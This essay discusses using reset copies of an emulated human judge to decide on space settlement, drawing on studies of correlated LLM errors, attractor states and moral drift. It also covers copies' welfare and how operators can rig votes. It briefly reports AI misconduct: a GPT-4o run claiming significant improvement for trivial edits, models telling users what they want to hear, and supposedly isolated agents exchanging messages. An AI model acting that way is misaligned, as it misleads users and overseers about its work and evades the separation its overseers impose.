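It would be reassuring if an ensemble built from several different minds made independent mistakes. For language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this is far from true. One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If two models both chose wrong options at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. In fact, they did so about 60 per cent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. (These figures aren't the correlation ρ from the formula for the effective number of copies, so they cannot go straight into it.)

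Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. This may be partly because accurate models get the easy questions right and fail mainly on misleading ones, or on questions where the official answer is wrong. Similarly, operators who choose the best available people to scan might end up with excellent judges who all fail on the same hard questions.

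Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview at all. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the difference is legitimate, since every employer may rightly reject a poorly qualified applicant, but twenty rejections still contain much less information than twenty independent ones would.

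Copies of a single model can converge on strange behaviour when they talk to each other. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 repeatedly ended in what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner, and the effect builds up over many turns.

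Most people would find it easier to believe that the copies shared a disposition, which conversation with a like-minded partner brought out, than that they had discovered a spiritual truth. But operators might be less sceptical of a solemn conviction about settlement if nine out of ten pairs of judges reached it, especially if the operators found it attractive.

Ko and Geiping looked for milder forms of this in debates of 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. When two copies of one model debated, their replies ended in a region characteristic of that model. The distance from that region to any other model's was greater than the typical spread within it. When they repeated selected debates with three different random seeds, the replies ended in much the same places. The regions also appeared when neither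 copy had a side to defend.

In those discussions without assigned sides, the models also settled on different opinions. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The models didn't become steadily more extreme, so copies that talk to each other don't necessarily radicalize. However, an operator who reran only one of these models would find a stable opinion and might not realize that another model had a different but equally stable one.

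When two different models debated, their final replies were on average about 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Sometimes one model moved more than the other. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. Most of this convergence was in style, and partners could sound alike while still disagreeing. Even so, it is another reason for operators to collect verdicts before any discussion. Operators should also check that copies cannot communicate when they are meant to be separate, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

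### Models that reconsider their values

A direct test would have one model reflect at length on a hard moral question, reset it, and repeat this many times under varied conditions. The closest experiment is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), where six models wrote and revised their own standing instructions, starting with none. In each round, the model drafted a version, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it and wrote a handover message for the next round, or declared the work finished. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves, told them to make themselves happier, or gave them no goal. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54 runs.

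Whether a run stopped depended mainly on the model. The two Claude models declared the work finished in all 18 runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still did not stop. From version 49 to version 50, GPT-4o did little more than exchange adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", but claimed a significant improvement.

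Christiano's first design lets the modelled person decide when to stop thinking. If people differ as these models do, when a judge announces a conclusion may depend more on the judge's temperament than on the question. The number of versions also varied between identical runs. In three runs with no goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after one, two and seven versions.

The values the models wrote down were more stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' instructions and remained through more than a hundred revisions, although the wording kept changing. This is mildly encouraging for long chains of short sessions. But the weights never changed, so each model wrote every version with the same underlying training, much as every reset returns to the same day-zero judge. The experiment also measured the content of the instructions, and a model can write "honesty" in every version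 without behaving honestly.

Repeating an instruction can by itself make a model's answers more stable. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that performance levelled off when models were told round after round to correct their answers on moral grounds. The researchers attributed this to the instruction, which kept activating the same moral concepts until the model became less uncertain. If every briefing for the settlement judge ends with a reminder to consider future generations, the verdicts may stabilize for a similar reason. The operators could test this by leaving the reminder out of some briefings and comparing the verdicts.

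Discussion can also move moral verdicts in a consistent direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral cases alone with models that first discussed them in a group and then gave a private verdict. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by its overall consequences. If operators held a private vote after a discussion, it would not necessarily undo such a shift, because each copy would already have read the discussion.

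Models that agree on a verdict may do so for different reasons. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), another model listed the values behind each judgement. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical lists, the lists scored 0.40 to 0.48 when the judgements agreed and 0.25 to 0.30 when they disagreed. Some of the mismatch is noise, since the model that made the lists reproduced only about four in five values when it repeated the task.

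Consistency is similarly weak evidence of good judgement. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that several leading models gave inconsistent verdicts on cases that barely differed, even when told to follow a single school of ethics. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels by having it compare its own arguments in pairs and rewarding the better ones. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. But it still tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and describing a case differently could still change its answer.

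Operators who chose their settlement judge because it gave the same answer in all 24 orders of the arguments could make the same mistake. That judge might still change its answer from yes to no if the briefing called the settlers "deserters" instead of "pioneers".

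## Objections about the copies' welfare and the operators' power

Operators could look for that weakness by trying both words on fresh copies of the judge, then doing the same with every other loaded word in the briefing. Each trial would start a mind like hers and end it after the session. If emulated people have interests of their own, the tests that make a verdict more reliable may harm the people tested.

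Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively claim that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to put the chance that the emulation they imagine is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to go below 1 per cent for interests comparable to an ordinary human's. Even a 1 per cent chance matters when there are many copies. If ending a session would be death for a being with such interests, the expected toll of ending a thousand sessions would be ten deaths.

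### A death or a lost evening

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. In his example, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present when somebody pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. An analogy for a reset is harder to find because nobody can reset a living person. The closest comparisons are killing someone and making them forget an evening, which most people judge very differently.

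Shulman gives the case for the milder comparison by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological connectedness and continuity, not personal identity, are what matter in survival. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On this view, a stored file might preserve what matters about a person as well as a body does. Shulman also cites Hanson, who compares the loss to waking up after a night of carousing and remembering none of it. If the operators delete the settlement judge on Friday and start a fresh copy from Monday's saved state, the copy still has all her memories and plans up to Monday and lacks only those she formed after that.

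But the person who wakes up with a hangover is a later stage of the person who went drinking, whereas the fresh copy is not a later stage of the copy that the operators deleted on Friday. The two share a past up to Monday, and the memories and intentions that the deleted copy formed after that do not continue in anyone. Shulman recognized this difference. He reports a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. He notes that the question was about a person's future "descendants", not about "copy-siblings" with a common ancestor.

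On the opposing view, each deleted copy loses a future of its own. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation whose makers delete many copies of her while making her safe. They allow that a person might survive some kinds of splitting or memory erasure, but not the deletion of a whole copy. In a *Minds and Machines* article quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Michael Cerullo argues that people must accept the possibility that personal identity can branch, with each copy keeping a continuity of consciousness with the original. If so, Friday's copy has as good a claim to be the judge as any other. She may have made a friend since Monday, or be halfway through an argument she badly wants to finish.

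The two views also disagree about short sessions. If a reset is like forgetting, a judge who loses a week has less to regret at each reset than one who loses ten years. But if a reset is a death, splitting a ten-year session into week-long ones raises the number of deaths from one to about 520, so the schedule that best limits drift may also cause the most deaths.

### Consent on Monday and on Thursday

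The judge can agree before the scan to being copied, reset and rerun. Emma could not, because her makers combined the scans of thousands of people and trained the result for millions of subjective years. Any consent she gave would have come from the process it was supposed to authorize. A judge copied from one willing person doesn't have this problem, provided the operators don't alter the copy afterwards.

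Her consent may still be inadequate. She has never been an emulation, so she can't know much about what she is agreeing to. If each copy is a separate person, she is also agreeing on behalf of other people. Bradley and Saad add that agreement at one stage does not guarantee agreement at later ones, since the mind that agreed may have changed.

Suppose a copy says she no longer wants the operators to delete her. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw, whatever they signed at the start, which supports letting her withdraw too. So does Bostrom and Shulman's point that current AI training would be extremely unethical to use on humans, partly because it makes no provision for release or a change of treatment if the subject comes to want it. But Shulman also describes a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up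 her projects and commitments. A judge with the same attitude might ask the operators in advance to ignore any later change of mind.

To do as the judge asked on Monday, the operators would have to dismiss her copy's wish to withdraw on Thursday as drift, when it could easily be the result of learning. By Thursday the copy knows what it is like to expect deletion the next day, which the judge could only imagine on Monday. The case for letting the copy withdraw therefore seems stronger, even though the judge promised not to.

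A right to withdraw could distort the result, because the copies who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 36 judges would vote "no" and 12 "yes", but six of the 12 withdraw because they have begun to imagine lives of their own on the ships. The vote is then 36 to 6, and the share of "no" votes rises from 75 to 86 per cent. The operators should ask each departing judge for her current opinion, record it if she is willing to give it, and report the result with and without those judges.

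Resets also make it easy to obtain consent dishonestly. If a copy refuses, the operators can reset her, reword the request and try again. If one copy in ten agrees, 22 attempts will produce at least one agreement about 90 per cent of the time. The copy who agrees does not know that the others refused. A fair procedure would count all refusals and tell each new copy about them.

A more thorough approach is to create minds that don't refuse. Shulman expects that psychological techniques could make an emulation more willing to sacrifice herself. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent, but they don't think consent is always enough. Operators might engineer the consent, or copy one unusually compliant individual until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass.

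Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious instrument built to enjoy flying into the sun to collect data. It knows how it came to want this, and it approves. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating such a being would still be wrong if its mission were trivial, because the being would lack self-respect. A copy whose only job is to test whether "pioneers" produces more "yes" votes than "deserters" might reasonably complain that its task is trivial, even though settling other stars is not.

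### Distress in every rerun

A reset erases the memory of distress, but the distress still happened. Suppose each copy of the judge spends an hour in distress after learning that she is a copy with a week to live. Over a thousand sessions, that adds up to about six weeks of distress. Each copy can complain only about her own hour, so the operators may never learn the total unless they keep a record.

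Bostrom and Shulman claim that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. If that is right, exact reruns are hard to justify, because they repeat everything the deliberator suffered in reaching her conclusion and reveal nothing new about it.

Operators might compensate by giving the final copy a long and pleasant retirement. Bradley and Saad object that a benefit to one individual does not make up for a wrong to another, just as a thief does not make up for a theft by giving a stranger a generous gift. The operators could answer that all the copies are one person. But then that person has gone through the hour of distress a thousand times, and the operators cannot consistently count the harm as one hour for each of a thousand people.

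It would be better to prevent the distress. The operators could watch the first few sessions closely and stop the remaining ones if something went badly wrong. Sandberg warned, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that an emulation may be unable to express its wishes, so the operators would need to look at more than what the copies told them. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to spend the overwhelming majority of their time in better-than-neutral states. This is a sensible aim, but it limits how far the operators can match the judge's mood to the question, and a judge who can never feel distressed might take the loss of a ship with ten thousand people on board too lightly.

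Hiding the facts from the copies would avoid some distress. In the story about Emma, her makers find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. The settlement judge might also think more clearly if she believed she was an ordinary woman on a week's retreat. But Bradley and Saad count deception among ten ways Emma's makers wrong her, along with surveillance, confinement and wrongful destruction. Several of these are also used to make an emulation safe, so a project that relies on them can't easily treat the copies better without giving up some control.

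### Archives instead of deletion

The operators could pause a copy at the end of her session and store her. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the most advanced current AI systems, so that later people could revive them and improve their existences. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on storage may be reasonable. A human emulation would have at least as strong a claim to being stored.

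If storing every final state costs too much, they would accept storing enough information to reconstruct it exactly. For an emulation, that means the original saved state, every input from its surroundings, and the random numbers used. This probably takes less space, but to recover the final state, the operators have to rerun the whole session, including anything painful that happened in it.

Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. Backups reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation, and it is unclear when to make them or what would stop someone from eventually destroying them. Archiving a copy is also hard to distinguish from deleting her if nobody ever runs her again. But a paused copy has not yet lost her future, and a thousand years of storage would feel to her like no time, so archiving seems clearly better than deletion if the operators seriously commit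 to reviving people.

Under that commitment, a thousand sessions would eventually add a thousand citizens who began with the same opinions. Bostrom and Shulman think that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. The operators could agree in advance that all copies of the judge will share a single vote, but each copy might reasonably resent this after a few decades of living separately.

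Archives would also help with the problem of who volunteers. If sessions end in deletion, the people who accept the job will probably be those who don't regard deletion as death and those who, like the soldier, do but would die for the cause. Both groups may care less than most people about whether a particular individual continues to exist. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but no worse than everyday deletion and replacement for a society of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. Judges who share that attitude might accept a dangerous settlement programme that others would reject. A promise of continued life would let the operators recruit people who strongly object to dying.

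### How to get a "yes" out of a judge who says "no"

The operators also decide what reaches the public. They choose the saved state, the briefings, the conditions to vary, the number of reruns and the rule for combining the answers. For example, if they have saved the judge on five different days and written two versions of a briefing, each with four arguments that can go in 24 orders, they can choose among 240 starting arrangements without lying.

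The operators can also repeat the session. Suppose the judge has a one-in-five chance of saying "yes" in each session, independently of the others. The chance of at least one "yes" in ten sessions is then about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At 260 times the speed of a living person, a week-long session takes about 39 minutes, so one machine could finish all ten in about six and a half hours.

| What the operators do | Chance that they can announce a "yes" |
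|---|---|
| Run one session and publish it | 20% |
| Run 11 sessions and publish the majority | 1.2% |
| Run ten sessions and publish any "yes" | 89% |
| Hold the 11-session vote 100 times and publish any majority for "yes" | 69% |

A majority vote protects against one lucky session, but it does little to stop operators who can keep holding votes. A hundred votes would require 1,100 sessions, which one machine could run in about a month.

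Selection of this kind also makes the published verdict almost worthless as evidence. Suppose outsiders don't know whether the judge says "yes" to settlement in one session out of five or in four out of five. If the operators run one session and publish the result, a "yes" is four times as likely if the judge's rate is four in five than if it is one in five. If they run ten sessions and publish a "yes" whenever they get at least one, a published "yes" is only about 1.12 times as likely at the higher rate.

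Operators can cheat without hiding any votes if they choose when to stop counting. Suppose a judge says "yes" in 40 per cent of sessions. If the number of sessions is fixed at 11, the majority is "yes" about 25 per cent of the time. If operators who want a "yes" can run as many sessions as they like and stop as soon as "yes" is ahead, they succeed about 67 per cent of the time (0.4/0.6).

The rule for combining votes gives the operators another opportunity to influence the result. If 36 of 48 judges say no, a simple majority blocks the ships. If blocking them takes four-fifths of the judges, the ships leave, because 36 is only three-quarters. Somebody could defend either rule in good faith before the vote, but anyone who chooses between them afterwards is also deciding whether the ships leave.

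### Fixed rules, complete records and rival teams

The obvious remedy is for the operators to publish their choices before the first session, including when they will stop and how they will count. Agreement is also easiest to get then. In discussing AI systems that give neutral answers to disputed questions, Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that partisans who believe they are right have reason to support an accurate process before they know whom it will favour.

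Fixed rules do not prevent rehearsals. The operators could run a thousand sessions in secret, find a briefing that reliably produces "yes", register it and then hold one honest public vote. Experimenters can also rehearse with human volunteers, but they need new people each time, whereas operators with a saved state can rehearse on the judge herself. A public lottery, held after the briefings are final, could choose the order of the arguments and the random numbers. This would stop operators from exploiting a particular order they had found in rehearsal, but not from using a briefing that favours settlement in every order.

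Publishing every run would reveal whether the operators had repeated votes or stopped when it suited them. Because a digital emulation is repeatable, an outsider with the saved state, the inputs and the random numbers could rerun a published session to check that it happened as described. But another copy would have to live through the session, and anyone who receives the saved state can search it for arguments that the judge cannot resist. The check also can't reveal a session that the operators never recorded.

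Somebody has to inspect the computers to rule out secret sessions. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to oversee any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports whether a crime is happening and then discards its memories of everything else. That would protect the operators' legitimate secrets and some of the judge's privacy. Publishing the full transcripts would leave her little privacy, since people could read everything she said and perhaps much of what she thought. The operators could instead give complete transcripts to a few auditors and publish only the settings, verdicts and reasons.

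Rival teams could write the briefings, so that people who want settlement and people who oppose it can each correct the other's omissions. This might work like the joint inspection teams in Shulman's treaty example, where both sides would see the same incoming information and every member would have an independent way to alert the outside world. For treaties enforced by AI, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less technically skilled side could design the system and let the more skilled side inspect it, which makes it harder for the skilled side to hide something in the design. Similarly, the less skilled team could write the software that runs the vote.

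Having two teams brief the judge only helps if the teams disagree about the things that matter. If the operators appoint both, they might choose one team that wants to send ships this century and another that wants to send them next century, and nobody would explain to the judge why humanity might stay at home. Opponents of the project should therefore choose at least one team themselves. They should also have a say in the wording of the question, because even a balanced briefing on when humanity should leave doesn't address whether it should leave at all.

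### Resets that stop reflection

Operators can follow all of these rules and still use the judge to keep society as it is. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that its methods for preventing drift would reduce all kinds of change in values, including change that comes from reflection and learning more about the world. It adds that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. It describes the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use them.

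Suppose the judge says "no" in the first year, and an institution enforces her answer. Every decade it wakes fresh copies of her, briefs them and announces that they still say no. After a thousand years it can cite a hundred consecutive verdicts, all from copies of the same woman's mind as it was on a single Monday. If some copies begin to doubt the ban after a long session, the reset removes their doubts. An institution that could read the copies' thoughts might catch the doubts even earlier. *AGI and Lock-in* lists doubt about the institution's original principles among the patterns that such monitoring might reveal.

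The institution could also control what the judges hear. If an argument repeatedly unsettles them, the institution could build a simple AI system to recognize it and keep it out of every later briefing. This filter would remove good arguments along with manipulative ones, because both change minds. With enough power, the institution could also stop everyone else from studying such ideas. Values that people would find incoherent on reflection could then survive indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

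An institution extremely worried about drift might also halt technological progress, so that its judges never face a dilemma their original had not considered. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that this could prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The ban on space settlement would then become permanent, even though the judge was asked only whether humanity should settle space soon.

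Society could lose the ability to change its mind without anyone intending it at the start. An institution can gradually become more stable, first planning to last a few decades and later a few centuries. Each extension might look like a modest precaution, and there may be no single year in which society loses that ability.

### What an unchanged copy should be allowed to do

There is still a good case for keeping the day-zero judge, since later generations could ask her about choices nobody foresaw at the start. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states could approve or veto later changes to a mind after seeing their effects. This would be especially useful against changes that remove the wish to reverse them. For example, if a judge has learned to love obedience, her earlier self might ask for her independence to be restored when she would not.

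A permanent veto would give an emulation's earlier self too much power. If somebody had stored a thoughtful European judge in 1700 and required her approval for every later change in moral opinion, she might have prevented some terrible ideologies but also rejected votes for women. Each reset would have returned her to the beliefs that led to that rejection.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A reference copy could serve in such an institution as a witness who can delay changes. If she objected to a change, its supporters would have to answer her in public and wait, perhaps for ten years, before voters made the final decision. Voters could also store reference copies of other people from other generations, so that one person's values on one day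 did not become the standard for everyone. The voters' own values could still drift gradually, but they would at least hear from someone whose values had not drifted with theirs.

The reference copy would suffer under this arrangement. Every time the operators woke her, she would find that everyone she knew was dead, and she would have only a short session to understand a world stranger than the last. Letting her stay awake between consultations would be kinder, but she would then start to change along with everyone else.
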